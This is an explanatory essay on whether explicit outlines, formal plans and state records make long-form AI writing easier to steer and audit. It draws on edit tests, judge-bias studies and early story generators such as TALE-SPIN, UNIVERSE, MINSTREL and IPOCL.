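# Do explicit plans make long-form AI writing easier to steer and audit?

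## What is an explicit plan, and what would it take to steer or audit with one?

In long-form generation, a computer program writes a text of thousands of words or more whose distant parts must fit together, such as a novel or a long report. Some programs write the prose directly from the request. Others first produce an explicit plan, a readable statement of what the text will contain, and then use it to write the text. Most of the evidence on such plans comes from fiction, where researchers have studied story-writing programs for more than fifty years.

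The programs fall into three broad designs. A symbolic system, like the earliest story generators, builds stories from hand-written rules and formal descriptions of events. An end-to-end system turns a request into finished text without a separate plan that a person can inspect or edit. A hybrid system combines a neural network that writes the prose with a separate plan or a running record of the story. Botelho (2021), in *A guided journey through non-interactive automatic story generation*, similarly divides programs that learn from examples into those that learn explicit story patterns and then build from them, and those that learn to produce the story directly.

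### Why consistency gets harder with length

A language model, the kind of neural network behind today's chatbots, writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the network uses the request and the text so far to assign a probability to every possible next token. A program then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The network may hold a latent plan, an internal representation of something it will write later that also shapes what it writes before then. But this process doesn't give readers a list of what the story has established. If a character breaks a wrist in chapter 1, chapter 9 stays consistent only if those earlier words still influence the network's predictions enough.

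*Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo et al., 2026) measured how unsure two models were where their stories contradicted themselves, using entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th candidate token. Entropy is zero when one token is certain and one bit when two are equally likely. Passages with contradictions averaged 1.28 bits in both models, compared with 1.07 and 1.14 bits for the stories as a whole. The difference is modest and does not prove that uncertainty causes the errors. The errors also differed in how far they were from the fact they contradicted. Contradictions about geography came, on average, 31% of the story's length later, while slips of narrative perspective came within 5%.

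Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, argue that the burden grows faster than the text, because every new passage must fit everything before it. Suppose each chapter adds ten facts. A four-chapter story then requires 60 checks of a chapter against an earlier fact, while a forty-chapter novel requires 7,800, or 130 times as many for ten times the length. Measured errors have grown more slowly than this. Li and colleagues found that errors rose roughly linearly in stories with a target length of 8,000 to 10,000 words.

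### One story in three forms

Take an invented story in four chapters. An outline is an explicit plan in ordinary language, usually a list of chapters, scenes or events:

1. Marta, who runs a ferry, finds a ledger showing that the harbour master, Olsen, has been selling the town's fuel.
2. She gives the ledger to her brother Piet for safekeeping.
3. A storm sinks the ferry, and Marta swims ashore.
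4. Piet produces the ledger at the town meeting, and Olsen resigns.

A formal plan puts the same events into a notation that a program can check. According to the narratology reference entry *Story Generator Algorithms*, a planning program starts with an initial state of the world and a goal, then searches for a sequence of actions that leads from one to the other. It uses each action's preconditions (what must be true before the action) and postconditions (what is true after it). In this example, the initial state places Marta and the ledger in the harbour office, and the goal is Olsen's resignation.

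| Chapter | Action | Precondition | Postcondition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | take (Marta, ledger) | Marta and the ledger are in the office | Marta has the ledger |
| 2 | give (Marta, Piet, ledger) | Marta has the ledger and Piet is with her | Piet has the ledger |
| 3 | sink (storm, ferry) | The ferry is at sea | The ferry and all objects aboard are lost |
| 4 | show (Piet, ledger, meeting) | Piet has the ledger and is at the meeting | Olsen has resigned |

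A state record is a structured list of what is currently true in the story, which the program updates as it writes. The one that Wan and Chen designed has separate entries for characters, for past events that the outline does not already contain, and for promises the story has yet to keep. After chapter 3 it might read:

- **Characters:** Marta is ashore with a broken wrist. Piet has the ledger but has not opened it.
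- **Past events:** Olsen saw Marta leave the harbour office.
- **Open promises:** An unsigned note warned Marta not to sail, and nobody yet knows who wrote it.

Suppose an editor changes chapter 2 so that Marta hides the ledger aboard the ferry. The outline allows this, and a hurried reader may not notice that chapter 4 has become impossible. A program working from the formal plan can find the error, because the ledger sank with the ferry and Piet can no longer show it. The same program would miss a chapter 4 in which Marta rows across the harbour with both hands, because the formal plan doesn't mention her injured wrist. The writing model made up that detail along the way, and only the state record includes it. Most of a state record describes what has already happened and so isn't a plan, but its open promises are, because they list what later chapters must deliver.

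All three forms deal mainly with what happens. In *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding*, Liu, Joshi and Dawson (2026) explain that scholars of narrative separate a story's events in chronological order, the fabula, from how they are told, the discourse. A novel could open at the town meeting and tell the rest in flashback without changing any row of the table. Someone who wants to change the tone or pace will find little to edit in such a plan.

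### Steering, audit and the two links they need

Steering means changing the text in an intended way by changing an instruction, a plan or a state record. The survey *Automatic Story Generation* (2021) defines controllability more loosely, as the ability of a user's input to influence the result, so almost any edit would meet its standard. The stricter definition matters because models can also make changes that weren't requested. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025), models asked to change only how hard a text was to read also changed its formality.

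Auditing a text means finding out what it contains, where its faults are and what caused them. A plan can help with auditing but not steering, or the reverse. The state record above would help someone check chapters 1 to 3, but editing it wouldn't change those chapters and could steer only chapter 4. An instruction to make the ending sadder may steer the text well enough but would give little help in auditing it.

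Steering and auditing with a plan both require that a person can understand and change the plan, and that the text follows it. A person may be unable to understand or change a formal plan with a thousand preconditions, and even when an outline is easy to read, the text may not follow it. If the text doesn't follow the plan, a steering failure is easy to see because editing the plan has no effect. An audit can fail without anyone noticing, because the reviewer may approve a sound outline and miss a contradiction in the text.

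Plan adherence, the natural thing to measure, is how far the finished text or action carries out the plan. High adherence does not prove that the plan influenced the result. A model asked for a story about a corrupt harbour master may well end it with a resignation whether or not an outline calls for one.

### The edit test

The direct check is an edit test, in which a tester changes one item of the plan, holds the rest fixed, and sees whether the text changes to match. If the edit to chapter 3 of the outline has a fire destroy the ferry instead of a storm, the new chapter 3 should contain a fire, and chapter 4 should not mention storm damage. A careful tester also reruns the unchanged plan, because most systems pick tokens partly at random and two runs will differ even when the plan is the same. It is also useful to try a placebo edit, which should leave the result unchanged. *Correctness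 Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) pairs each edit that should change a model's answer with a rewording that should not.

*Persona-Guided Planning for Controlling the Protagonist's Persona in Story Generation* (2022) describes an early, similar test, which swapped the main character's description and checked whether each story fitted its own description better than nine others. Plan&Write, a system that plans a storyline before writing, scored 10.6%, compared with about 10% for guessing.

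The fullest test of this kind so far comes from outside fiction. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) had twelve models fill in a checklist, a query or a step-by-step trace before giving a decision, on tasks where this intermediate step fully determines the correct decision. They then edited the step and asked again. On three of the four tasks, the decision matched the model's own intermediate step about 20 percentage points more often than it matched the step both before and after the edit. Edits that introduced an error also tended to change the decision more reliably than edits that corrected one, which suggests that repairing a text through its plan may be difficult. Most of the failures disappeared when an external program computed the decision. That solution isn't available for prose, because no formula turns an outline into a chapter, and somebody has to judge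 whether the new chapter fits.

Passing the test shows that a plan influences the output, but not that it improves it. In *Knowing What to Solve Before How* (2026), a model wrote a short "preplan" before solving mathematics problems. Replacing it with the preplan for a different problem cut one model's accuracy from 97.2% to 46.8%, so the model was clearly using the preplan. Replacing it with an empty placeholder cut accuracy only to 94.2%, which means the correct preplan had added just three percentage points.

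*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) points out that a model may change its answer after an edit simply because it rereads the altered text, even if the original step played no part in the original answer. This hardly matters for steering, since the edit worked. It is a further problem for auditors, because the changed answer is weaker evidence than it seems of what caused the original one.

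### Four outcomes, and how studies score them

People who favour explicit plans tend to claim that they bring better prose, fewer contradictions, more control and easier checking. A system can improve one of these without changing the others. In *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025) separated quality from control by asking people to reproduce an output that the same model had already made, which ensured that the model could produce it. Across ten image generators, raters found 60% of the attempts unsatisfactory. The fifth attempt was closer to the target than the first only 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A smaller study of language models gave similar results.

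Most studies of story generators measure only the prose and the contradictions. *STORYTELLER* (2025), for example, presents a planning system and scores its stories on creativity, coherence, engagement and relevance. *DOC* (2022), an exception, let people edit outlines and then asked them separately about control, faithfulness to their intentions, ease of use and quality. Their opinions of the stories ranged from disappointed to pleased, but they said the system followed their outlines more closely than an earlier one did. Testing the fourth outcome would mean timing people as they look for faults, with and without a plan, and counting the faults they find.

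Scores for the prose come from people or from other models. Human ratings have the better reputation, but studies often use few raters and describe their methods incompletely. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, read 284 papers on long-form generation and found that the most common number of raters was three. Nearly a quarter of the papers didn't report how many raters they used, and only about half described their instructions to raters. In story generation, raters were usually asked whether the story was coherent. Half of all the papers also used a model as a judge.

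A language-model judge is a model told to score a text or pick the better of two. It is cheap and fast, but not very reliable on fiction. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared such judges with human experts. On pairs of creative texts, the judges agreed with the experts about 58% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Some of the disagreement is a matter of taste, which also varies among people, but taste cannot explain why the order of the texts mattered. Swapping the two texts made GPT-4o-mini reverse its choice in 78.7% of the creative pairs, and Kimi-K2.6, the most consistent judge, in 10.6%. Judges also overrated long answers with little substance. One gave 9.26 to a long technical answer that barely addressed the question, while the human score was 5.87.

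Other judging biases bear more directly on stories. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people rated human and AI stories about the same on nine of eleven measures and the AI stories slightly higher on the other two. The model judge strongly favoured the AI stories and gave all of them perfect marks on several measures. *The Silent Judge* (2025) found that judges preferred texts labelled "new" or "expert", especially in creative writing, without acknowledging the label's influence. *Deep Research* (2025) also reports a preference for longer answers. If a planning system writes longer and tidier stories than its rival, a judge with these biases may favour it for reasons unrelated to the plan.

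Counting contradictions looks more objective. The usual measure is consistency error density, the number of contradictions a judge finds per 10,000 words; lower is better. Without this correction for length, GPT-4o and GPT-5 would look equally consistent in the tests by Li and colleagues. Both averaged 0.09 errors per story, but GPT-4o wrote about 1,200 words and GPT-5 about 9,000, so their densities were 0.711 and 0.113. *ConWriter* (2026) recommends reading the density together with the length of the output, since a model that stops early has had less chance to make errors.

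The error count still depends on how many errors the judge notices. Li and colleagues planted 1,000 contradictions in 200 stories. Their automated checker found 55% of them, and professional web novelists found 17.1%. The novelists got through all 200 stories in two days at a dollar a story, which may explain part of their score, but unaided reading is still a weak form of audit. Model judges also miss more errors in very long texts. Wan and Chen saw the measured error density for an earlier version of their system fall by about 40% between 20,000 and 50,000 words, and again between 50,000 and 100,000, because the judge was missing more errors. They now have the judge check roughly the last 10,000 words against everything before and count only the errors that surface there.

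Densities from different studies are not comparable either, so only differences within a single study are of much use as evidence. DOME, a system that plans with an outline and a database of story facts, scored 1.03 in tests by Li and colleagues but between 6.9 and 9.6 in tests by Wan and Chen, who used a different judge and different writing models.

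## What could people see and change in the first story generators?

Programmers wrote every rule and fact in the first story generators by hand, so these systems should be the easiest to steer and audit. One of the earliest, Sheldon Klein's Novel Writer (1973), produced short murder stories set in an English country house. Users supplied the characters' traits, which helped determine who killed whom. According to *Story Generator Algorithms*, little else could vary except the weapon, the person who discovered the killer, and the motive, which was always greed, anger, jealousy or fear.

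James Meehan wrote TALE-SPIN at Yale University in 1975 and 1976. He built a small simulated world and gave its animals needs, and the program worked out what they would do to meet those needs. His dissertation on the program, *The Metanovel* (Meehan, 1976), describes two ways of using it. In one, the user specifies the characters, their personalities and their relationships. In the other, the program makes those choices to produce fables like Aesop's.

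### How TALE-SPIN made a story

In *EP 5.2*, part of a book draft on digital fiction, Wardrip-Fruin (2008) follows one of Meehan's examples from beginning to end. The user first chose a bear and a bird. A short procedure created each animal along with its surroundings, so Arthur Bear came with a cave and a mountain, and George Bird with a nest, a maple tree and a meadow. The user then added a worm, said that Arthur knew where it was, and picked hunger as Arthur's problem from a list of four.

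TALE-SPIN stored every fact in a formal notation, with a label showing who believed it. Facts that were true in the story carried the program's own label. The program also stored each fact as either current or old. This memory was a state record, and it was richer than the ferry story's record in one respect, because it kept characters' mistaken beliefs separate from the truth.

Arthur's hunger set off a chain of rules and procedures:

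1. An inference rule turned the hunger into a goal, and a planning procedure looked in memory for honey or berries that Arthur owned or could locate. It found none and picked honey at random.
2. A second procedure, for getting hold of things, had a precondition: Arthur had to know where the honey was.
3. A third procedure, for finding things out, tried its methods in order. Arthur could consult a standard source (such as a clock, for the time), ask an expert, persuade a friend to tell him, or persuade somebody else to find out.
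4. Persuasion had its own list of methods, which were asking, giving a reason, bargaining and threatening.

Whenever a method depended on a fact that wasn't in memory, the program asked the user for it. For example, it asked whether Arthur thought George liked him. The user answered "a lot", so Arthur walked to the maple tree and asked George about honey.

Before George replied, the program applied its inference rules to his beliefs to check whether answering would have any consequence that made him happy or sad. It found none and, after consulting the user, had George lie. George described a bee called Ivan who kept honey in a redwood tree. The program added the tree to the world, but it added the bee and the honey only to the animals' memories. Arthur went to look, found no bee, and concluded that George had lied. He came back and offered George the worm in exchange for Ivan's real location,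 but George ate the worm and made fun of him. The program would have tried threats next, but the user had answered that Arthur felt a little dominated by George. That ruled threats out, and Arthur stayed hungry.

By then the user had answered more than a dozen questions, but the answers could only affect how the story reached its ending. As Wardrip-Fruin points out, neither animal knew of any food for bears in this world, so Arthur was bound to fail from the moment the user made him hungry. The ending depended on an earlier choice, when the program offered to create some berries and the user took a worm instead. Nothing on the screen showed that this choice was the important one. If the user had created berries and Arthur had known about them, he would probably have eaten and the story would have been very short.

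### Tracing and repairing the "mis-spun" tales

Some of TALE-SPIN's stories went wrong in ways that amused Meehan, who called them mis-spun tales and pinned them up in the corridors at Yale. Wardrip-Fruin recounts three from the dissertation. Ryan, a narrative scholar, gives a fourth in *Story generation then and now*, which compares early programs with ChatGPT.

| What happened | Cause | Repair |
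|---|---|---|
| Henry Ant slips into a river next to his friend Bill Bird, can't call for help, and drowns. | Characters noticed each other only when one of them spoke. | Meehan made noticing follow automatically from a change of location, and Bill saved Henry. |
| Henry slips in again, and the story ends with "Gravity drowned." | Gravity was a character that took hold of Henry and moved them both into the river. Henry had a friend to rescue him, and gravity didn't. | Gravity now pushed Henry in without going along. |
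| Joe Bear offers Irving Bird a worm if Irving will say where some honey is. Joe has no worm, so he offers a worm for the location of a worm, and so on forever. | The program didn't check whether a character already had the same goal. | Meehan added the check, and had the program remember failed goals too. |
| In the fable of the fox and the crow, the crow eats the cheese, which leaves the fox with nothing to do. | A rule had characters eat any food they held. | Meehan made the crow not hungry. |

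These are successful audits, because in each case Meehan could trace a silly sentence to a particular rule or fact, change it, and get a sensible story. The first three repairs changed how the program worked in every story, but the last changed only one fact in one fable. The rule behind that error stayed in place and could still spoil any other plot in which a hungry animal has to hold on to its food.

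Meehan discovered these faults by running the program, even though he could read its rules. In a memoir published in Wardrip-Fruin's *The Story of Meehan's Tale-Spin* (2006), he recalled adding a new rule "without being able to predict exactly how that rule would interact" with the rest. Wardrip-Fruin compares TALE-SPIN with Choose Your Own Adventure books, in which rewriting one page leaves most of the others unchanged, whereas changing one rule or fact in TALE-SPIN could produce a completely different story. In an edit test, such a program would plainly respond to the edit, but not always as the editor wanted.

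Later programmers ran into the same difficulty. A comment under the memoir describes a rebuilt TALE-SPIN that supplied stories to Meta-AQUA, a story-understanding program. In one story, the police searched a house for drugs and beat up every member of the family, although nobody there knew where the drugs were. The rule for coercion had no precondition requiring the police to believe that their victim knew the answer.

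### Who could see the process?

The best-known TALE-SPIN stories are the mis-spun tales, and they give a misleading picture of the program. Meehan translated them by hand from the formal notation, so they read much better than the program's normal English. That English came from Mumble, a companion program that the Electronic Literature Organization describes as bare-bones, designed to fit into the little memory TALE-SPIN left free. Wardrip-Fruin argues that people who judged the system by its output, without knowing how it worked, often drew the wrong conclusions. For example, he considers George's deliberation the main psychological action of Arthur's story, but someone reading the finished text could easily see only a plain lie. Meehan made the same point in a passage that Ryan quotes, writing that the printed sentences "show just a tiny fraction of what the program really knows".

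One way to show people more is to print the program's inferences, as TALE-SPIN did in its verbose mode. Ryan reproduces part of one such story, which states that Tom Bee was in his beehive and that Tom knew he was in his beehive. The program needed facts like these to avoid absurdities, but they make it hard to find anything a reader might want to know. Even a full listing would not explain why Arthur went hungry. He went hungry because there was no food he could find, and a list of the program's inferences would not record that absence.

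An elaborate process may also have little effect on the result. The program's search through George's possible futures found nothing, and George lied only after the program had consulted the user. Someone who saw and admired the whole deliberation might well credit it with a decision it didn't produce.

So the audit was useful to Meehan, who could read the notation, knew the procedures and could rewrite them. Users saw only the next question, and readers saw only the story. The early programs kept a detailed account of who knew what and why each character acted, but almost nobody could consult it. Ryan adds that these programs couldn't answer questions about their own stories because they had no interface for asking.

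Nobody can consult the original today. Meehan searched his papers for the code without success and doubts that either of his universities kept a copy. The ELO hosts a simplified version, and its opening facts show how readable such a record can be. The locations of the honey and the worm both appear under "world". Irving Bird's facts include the honey's location but not the worm's, while Joe Bear's include the worm's but not the honey's. A reader can predict a bargain from those lines, and could probably prevent it by adding one line that tells Joe where the honey is.

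### UNIVERSE and the author's goals

TALE-SPIN could also produce a pointless story when every rule worked correctly, so a rule-by-rule audit would not find the problem. Turner and Dyer (1985), in *Thematic Knowledge, Episodic Memory and Analogy in MINSTREL, a Story Invention System*, quote one such story, in which John Bear is hungry, walks to a bush, eats the blueberries and is no longer very hungry. Each step follows from the one before. TALE-SPIN planned how its characters would reach their goals, but it did not plan the plot. Dehn, in *Story Generation After TALE-SPIN*, described the program's perspective as that of an "impartial world simulator" and proposed to simulate an author instead.

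UNIVERSE, which Michael Lebowitz developed at Columbia University in the mid-1980s, applied this idea to soap opera. It first created a cast with marriages, children and personality scores, then planned the story using the author's goals. One of these goals, "churn", was to keep two lovers apart, which a serial depends on even though the lovers would never choose it.

UNIVERSE drew on a library of plot fragments to reach its goals. *Story Telling as Planning and Learning* (Lebowitz, 1985) prints one fragment, "forced-marriage", in full. It has roles for two lovers, the woman's husband and the husband's parent, whose niceness score must be below −5. Its subgoals are listed in order: the parent threatens the woman, she leaves her lover, someone worries about him, he takes up with someone else, the parent is eliminated, and the woman divorces. Finally, the lovers are either reunited or churned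 again. At each step, UNIVERSE picked a goal that was ready to pursue and a fragment that would achieve it, preferring fragments that also served other goals. It then either printed an event or added new subgoals to its list.

This gave users much more direct control than TALE-SPIN's questions did. They could type in a goal for the plot and read a trace of how the program pursued it. Lebowitz ran something close to an edit test. Given the single goal of churning Liz and Neil, the program had Daphne seduce Neil, and later had Renee try to kill Stephano, the wicked father-in-law. He then added a second goal, to bring Renee and Neil together. This time Renee seduced Neil, and because that ruled her out as the killer, Alex attacked Stephano. The rest of the outline stayed the same. However, the first run had chosen between Daphne and Renee at random, so the program might also have picked Renee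 without the second goal.

Chance is less of a problem in a later pair of runs in *Planning Stories* (Lebowitz, 1987). Asked to churn a married couple, Joshua and Fran, the program listed ten possibilities and chose a fight about money. When Lebowitz also asked it to get Joshua together with a lawyer called Valerie, only one fragment was certain to achieve both goals. In it, a spinal injury paralyses Fran, and she tells Joshua she doesn't love him so as not to ruin his life. The user didn't ask for the accident, but the trace at least shows where it came from, since it names the fragment and lists Valerie as the third party.

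The ending was harder to control. In both of the 1985 runs, the program's last goal is to reunite Liz and Neil, and the trace stops at "no acceptable plans" without a reason. UNIVERSE printed events while it was still planning, so it couldn't go back and remove whatever was blocking the goal. Lebowitz admitted that the program often got into situations it couldn't resolve, but thought this mattered little because viewers forgive television writers for the same thing. That is a fair defence for a serial that never ends, but it wouldn't help an author who needs Olsen to resign in chapter 4.

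Even the person who wrote a plan may not understand all of it. Lebowitz worked out what each step of "forced-marriage" contributed and found that the scene in which someone worries about Neil had no causal role. Lebowitz proposed keeping it anyway, in case it served a purpose nobody had identified.

The most famous sample attributed to UNIVERSE is a paragraph about Liz, Tony and Neil, which Wardrip-Fruin (2008), in *EP 7.2*, traces to a summary of the television serial *Days of Our Lives*. Lebowitz had printed the summary as an example of what the program should one day produce, but several prominent authors presented it as the program's own work. UNIVERSE actually produced a series of one-line events from simple templates, and Wardrip-Fruin argues that nobody can know how well a full text would have conveyed the underlying plot.

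### MINSTREL and borrowed stories

Scott Turner began MINSTREL at the University of California, Los Angeles, in the 1980s and finished it in 1993. The program generated stories about King Arthur's knights. It started from a moral, such as "good deeds are rewarded", and built a plot by adapting episodes from its memory.

Turner and Dyer's early paper gives an example of how this was meant to work. The input is "A banker died." The program uses the banker to retrieve a summary of the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, stored under the moral about good deeds. It takes a plot skeleton from the film in which X helps Z, disaster strikes X, and Z rescues X. King Arthur's world has no banks, so the program searches for another kind of help. It retrieves a hermit who healed a knight and adapts this into an old woman who heals a knight. A consistency check then finds that the knight isn't injured, so the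 program adds a fight with a troll. A dragon later attacks the old woman, and the knight saves her.

The banker no longer appears in the story. In this design the user's sentence serves as a reminder, which the program doesn't have to use. That may be a reasonable model of how a chance remark inspires a novelist, but it is a poor way for a user to steer the story.

The finished program worked in a similar way. Ryan uses Turner's own trace to describe its best-known story. The user asks for a story about a knight who fails to get what he wants. MINSTREL retrieves a tale of thwarted love, filed under "Hasty Impulse Regretted", and fills in a short outline, which is an explicit plan in the full sense. In the outline, Lancelot loves Andrea, his love is thwarted, he acts in haste, and he learns too late that he was wrong.

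The program then has to supply the scenes. For Lancelot to act in haste, he must see Andrea kissing another knight. Nothing in MINSTREL's memory directly explains how he might come across them, but it does contain a modern story in which John's dog wants a walk and John runs into an old friend. MINSTREL replaces the dog with a horse, which carries Lancelot into the woods at the right moment. The program has no other chance meeting to draw on, so it uses the horse and the woods again to explain how Lancelot fell in love. Lancelot kills the other knight, who turns out to be Andrea's brother. He becomes a hermit and she becomes a nun, which is how MINSTREL ends all its stories of irreversible unhappiness.

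This is very useful to an auditor, who could learn exactly why a horse keeps taking Lancelot to the woods and see that giving the program more stories about chance meetings would fix the problem. Users can do much less with the program. Ryan notes that many requests produce no story because the program lacks the knowledge to develop them.

*Off the Beaten Plot*, a 2026 survey of story generators by Montfort and Kusnick, describes a successful adaptation by MINSTREL. Asked for a knight who kills himself, the program combined a knight killing a troll with a princess who drinks a potion to make herself ill, and had the knight drink a deadly potion. Other combinations produced nonsense. Each substitution is easy to inspect, but the program lacks the general knowledge to reject absurd ones.

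Montfort and Kusnick also mention a later reconstruction of the program by Brandon Tearse and colleagues, who found that the original's performance depended on Turner's carefully groomed library of cases. They had to change several parts of the method before it could build stories from a sparser, less orderly library. The trace of the Lancelot story, though an accurate account of one run, is therefore a poor guide to what would happen with different material.

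### MEXICA and revision

MEXICA, which Rafael Pérez y Pérez completed in 1999, alternates between two phases, as Montfort and Kusnick explain. During engagement, it adds events to the story one after another. Then, during reflection, it assesses how novel and interesting they are, deletes some, and checks that the story still makes sense. It also tracks the characters' feelings about each other. Changes in those feelings create tension, which the program tries to raise and then resolve.

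MEXICA gets the rules of its world, the Valley of Mexico before the Spanish conquest, from a set of earlier stories. Someone who wants different results can supply different stories instead of writing a rule for every situation. This steers the output less directly than giving UNIVERSE a goal, since a new example could affect many later stories and doesn't guarantee any particular scene.

The program has two advantages over UNIVERSE for anyone checking its work. It can take back an event that leads nowhere. It also represents tension explicitly, so a person with access to its records could see where the program rated the story as flat and what was true at that point. Finding out whether readers agree with those ratings would require asking them.

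### The price of writing everything down

Somebody had to write everything that people could inspect in these systems, and this took a lot of writing. According to Ryan, TALE-SPIN needed rules for the story of the fox and the crow saying that singing requires an open mouth, that an open mouth can't support a piece of cheese, and that unsupported objects fall. Ryan also reports that early story generation took more than 17,000 lines of code to produce a handful of stories. UNIVERSE had about 65 plot fragments in 1987, and Lebowitz thought a complete program would need many more.

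Lebowitz hoped UNIVERSE could extend its own library. In one experiment, "forced-marriage" became a more general fragment in which the lovers could be any two adults, either of them could have the troublesome spouse, and the parent's niceness score only had to be below 0. The program could then have a father threaten his daughter's husband, which the original fragment didn't allow. But Lebowitz had chosen these changes by hand. The planned analysis of how far a fragment could be generalized and still make sense did not yet exist, and he called the plausibility of the result "somewhat fortuitous".

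So much hand-written material raises doubt about whether the program or its programmer is telling the story. Ryan observes that one could credit MINSTREL's stories to Turner, who wrote the patterns behind them. Malcolm Ryan, commenting on Wardrip-Fruin (2006) in *Minstrel, Universe, and the Author*, objected more sharply that research reports on story generators tend to show a single impressive story without the input that produced it. The programmer may have hidden that story in the input for the program to find.

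If this is right, these systems are also weaker examples of control. A program that can tell only a few stories is easy to keep consistent, and its plans are easy to follow, because its author has already removed most of what could go wrong. Wardrip-Fruin's test is to add enough material for a variety of complete stories and see whether the method still works. UNIVERSE never had that much material. Later planners that check a story's causal structure can catch more errors, but someone still has to describe each possible action by hand.

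## What does a formal story plan guarantee?

The ferry story's formal plan is the kind a story planner produces from an author's starting facts, a goal and a library of possible actions. A planner keeps searching until it reaches the ending the author asked for, whereas TALE-SPIN ran its world forward and printed whatever happened. Many planners also record why each action is in the story.

This record consists of causal links. The link s₁ –p→ s₂ means that action s₁ makes fact p true and action s₂ needs p to be true. A third action threatens the link if it could fall between the two and make p false. Riedl and Young (2010), in *Narrative Planning*, treat a plan as causally complete when every fact that an action needs is established by the starting facts or an earlier action, and no threat remains. The characters can then carry out the actions in order, and the story will end as the author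 specified.

### Five actions and a magic lamp

Riedl and Young tested their planner on a story that loosely follows *Aladdin*. Five of its actions show how the links work. At the start, Aladdin and King Jafar are at the castle, and a dragon on the mountain has a magic lamp. The goal is for Jafar to have the lamp.

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Aladdin travels to the mountain | Aladdin is at the castle | Aladdin is at the mountain and no longer at the castle |
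| 2. Aladdin slays the dragon | Both are at the mountain, and both are alive | The dragon is dead |
| 3. Aladdin takes the lamp from the body | Both are at the mountain, and the dragon is dead and has the lamp | Aladdin has the lamp |
| 4. Aladdin travels to the castle | Aladdin is at the mountain | Aladdin is at the castle and no longer at the mountain |
| 5. Aladdin gives Jafar the lamp | Both are at the castle, and Aladdin has the lamp | Jafar has the lamp |

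The planner builds this sequence backwards. It begins with action 5, which achieves the goal but requires Aladdin to have the lamp and be at the castle. He is at the castle when the story opens, so the planner can link that precondition to the starting facts. To get him the lamp, it adds action 3, which requires the dragon to be dead (action 2) and Aladdin to be on the mountain (action 1).

Action 1 now creates a threat, because it takes Aladdin away from the castle before he can hand over the lamp. The planner would usually move the threatening action outside the link. But action 1 can't happen before the story starts, and it can't follow the gift, because Aladdin wouldn't yet have anything to give. The planner therefore drops the link to the starting facts and adds action 4 to bring him home. Action 4 would also create a threat if it came before the fight, so the planner places it after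 actions 2 and 3.

Suppose the author deletes action 2. The program follows its only outgoing link to action 3, which can't happen unless the dragon is dead. From there it follows the links to action 5 and then to the ending, and it reports that all three have lost their support. Action 4 still works, since Aladdin can go home without the lamp. If the author deletes action 4 instead, only action 5 and the ending fail.

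Like the ferry story's outline, an outline of this story would have no such links for a program to look up. With the fight removed, the outline would have Aladdin travel to the mountain, take the lamp from the dragon, and bring it back to Jafar. That reads well, and most people would assume he stole the lamp while the dragon slept.

The story in which Aladdin steals the lamp is a good one, and the planner rejects it only because its library has no action for stealing from a living dragon. If the world works as the library describes, the plan guarantees that the actions can happen in this order and will produce this ending.

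### Giving the characters reasons

An ordinary planner does not consider what the characters want. Riedl and Young give the example of an author who asks for a story that ends with a princess locked in a tower and a king dead. The planner may have the princess kill the king and then lock herself in. Every precondition holds, but a reader will wonder why she did either. The author could add a rule that princesses never kill kings, but this would also rule out stories in which a princess has a good reason to kill a king.

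Their own planner, IPOCL (Intent-based Partial Order Causal Link), separates the author's goal from the characters' goals. When it adds an action, it can choose one of the action's effects as the character's goal. It then opens a "frame of commitment", which records the character, the goal and the actions that serve it. An earlier event or a starting fact must give the character that goal. The plan is complete only when every action belongs to at least one frame, except accidents and other events that nobody has to intend.

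In the full *Aladdin* story, Jafar orders Aladdin, his loyal knight, to fetch the lamp. Jafar needs a reason to give that order, and he has one because he has fallen in love with Jasmine and the genie in the lamp can make her love him back. If the author deletes the order, the five actions remain causally sound, because none of them has it as a precondition, but they all lose their motive. IPOCL can list the actions that no longer have a motive, so an editor can check Aladdin's reason for going up the mountain as well as his ability to do it.

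A motive in this sense can be very thin. The author also wanted the genie dead, so IPOCL made the genie appear threatening to Aladdin, who killed it for that reason.

Riedl and Young tested whether readers understood the characters better in IPOCL's story. They gave IPOCL and an ordinary planner the same inputs and used templates to turn each program's first plan into simple English. In the ordinary planner's version, Aladdin fetches the lamp without anyone asking him to. Thirty-two computer science students each read one of the two stories and rated possible answers to "why" questions from 1 (very bad) to 4 (very good). One answer was that Aladdin killed the dragon because Jafar had ordered him to get the lamp. The researchers had already sorted the answers into good and poor using QUEST, a psychological model of how people answer questions about stories. If a story makes its characters'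 motives clear, its readers' ratings should match QUEST's classification.

| | Ordinary planner | IPOCL | One-tailed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rating of "good" answers | 2.99 | 3.20 | p < 0.0585 |
| Mean rating of "poor" answers | 1.30 | 1.19 | p < 0.05 |

Both differences were in the direction Riedl and Young predicted, but they were small, and only the second was significant at the usual 5% level. The study also compared only one pair of stories. The IPOCL story was longer and stated motives outright, in sentences such as "Aladdin wants King Jafar to have the magic lamp." Adding a few sentences like that to the ordinary story might have helped its readers just as much. Riedl and Young think the explicit statements made no difference, because people are good at inferring intentions. But they also noticed that readers tended to accept an explanation unless something in the story counted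 against it. Such readers may not need a planner to supply missing motives.

Searching for motives takes a lot of computation. The planner's first step was to add a wedding, an action with six effects. The groom and the bride could each want any one of the six or have no motive at this point, which gives 7 × 7 = 49 combinations. With two possible locations, there were 98 ways to add this single action. The program took about 12.3 hours to finish the plan, most of it spent managing memory, and generated 1.86 million partial plans.

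Even for this, Riedl and Young had to write a list of suitable goals for each character and have the program heavily penalize any others. Jafar's list had one entry, marrying Jasmine. With only a general-purpose guide, the program ran out of memory. The characters' reasons therefore came partly from the list, so the old suspicion that a programmer has hidden the story in the input applies here too.

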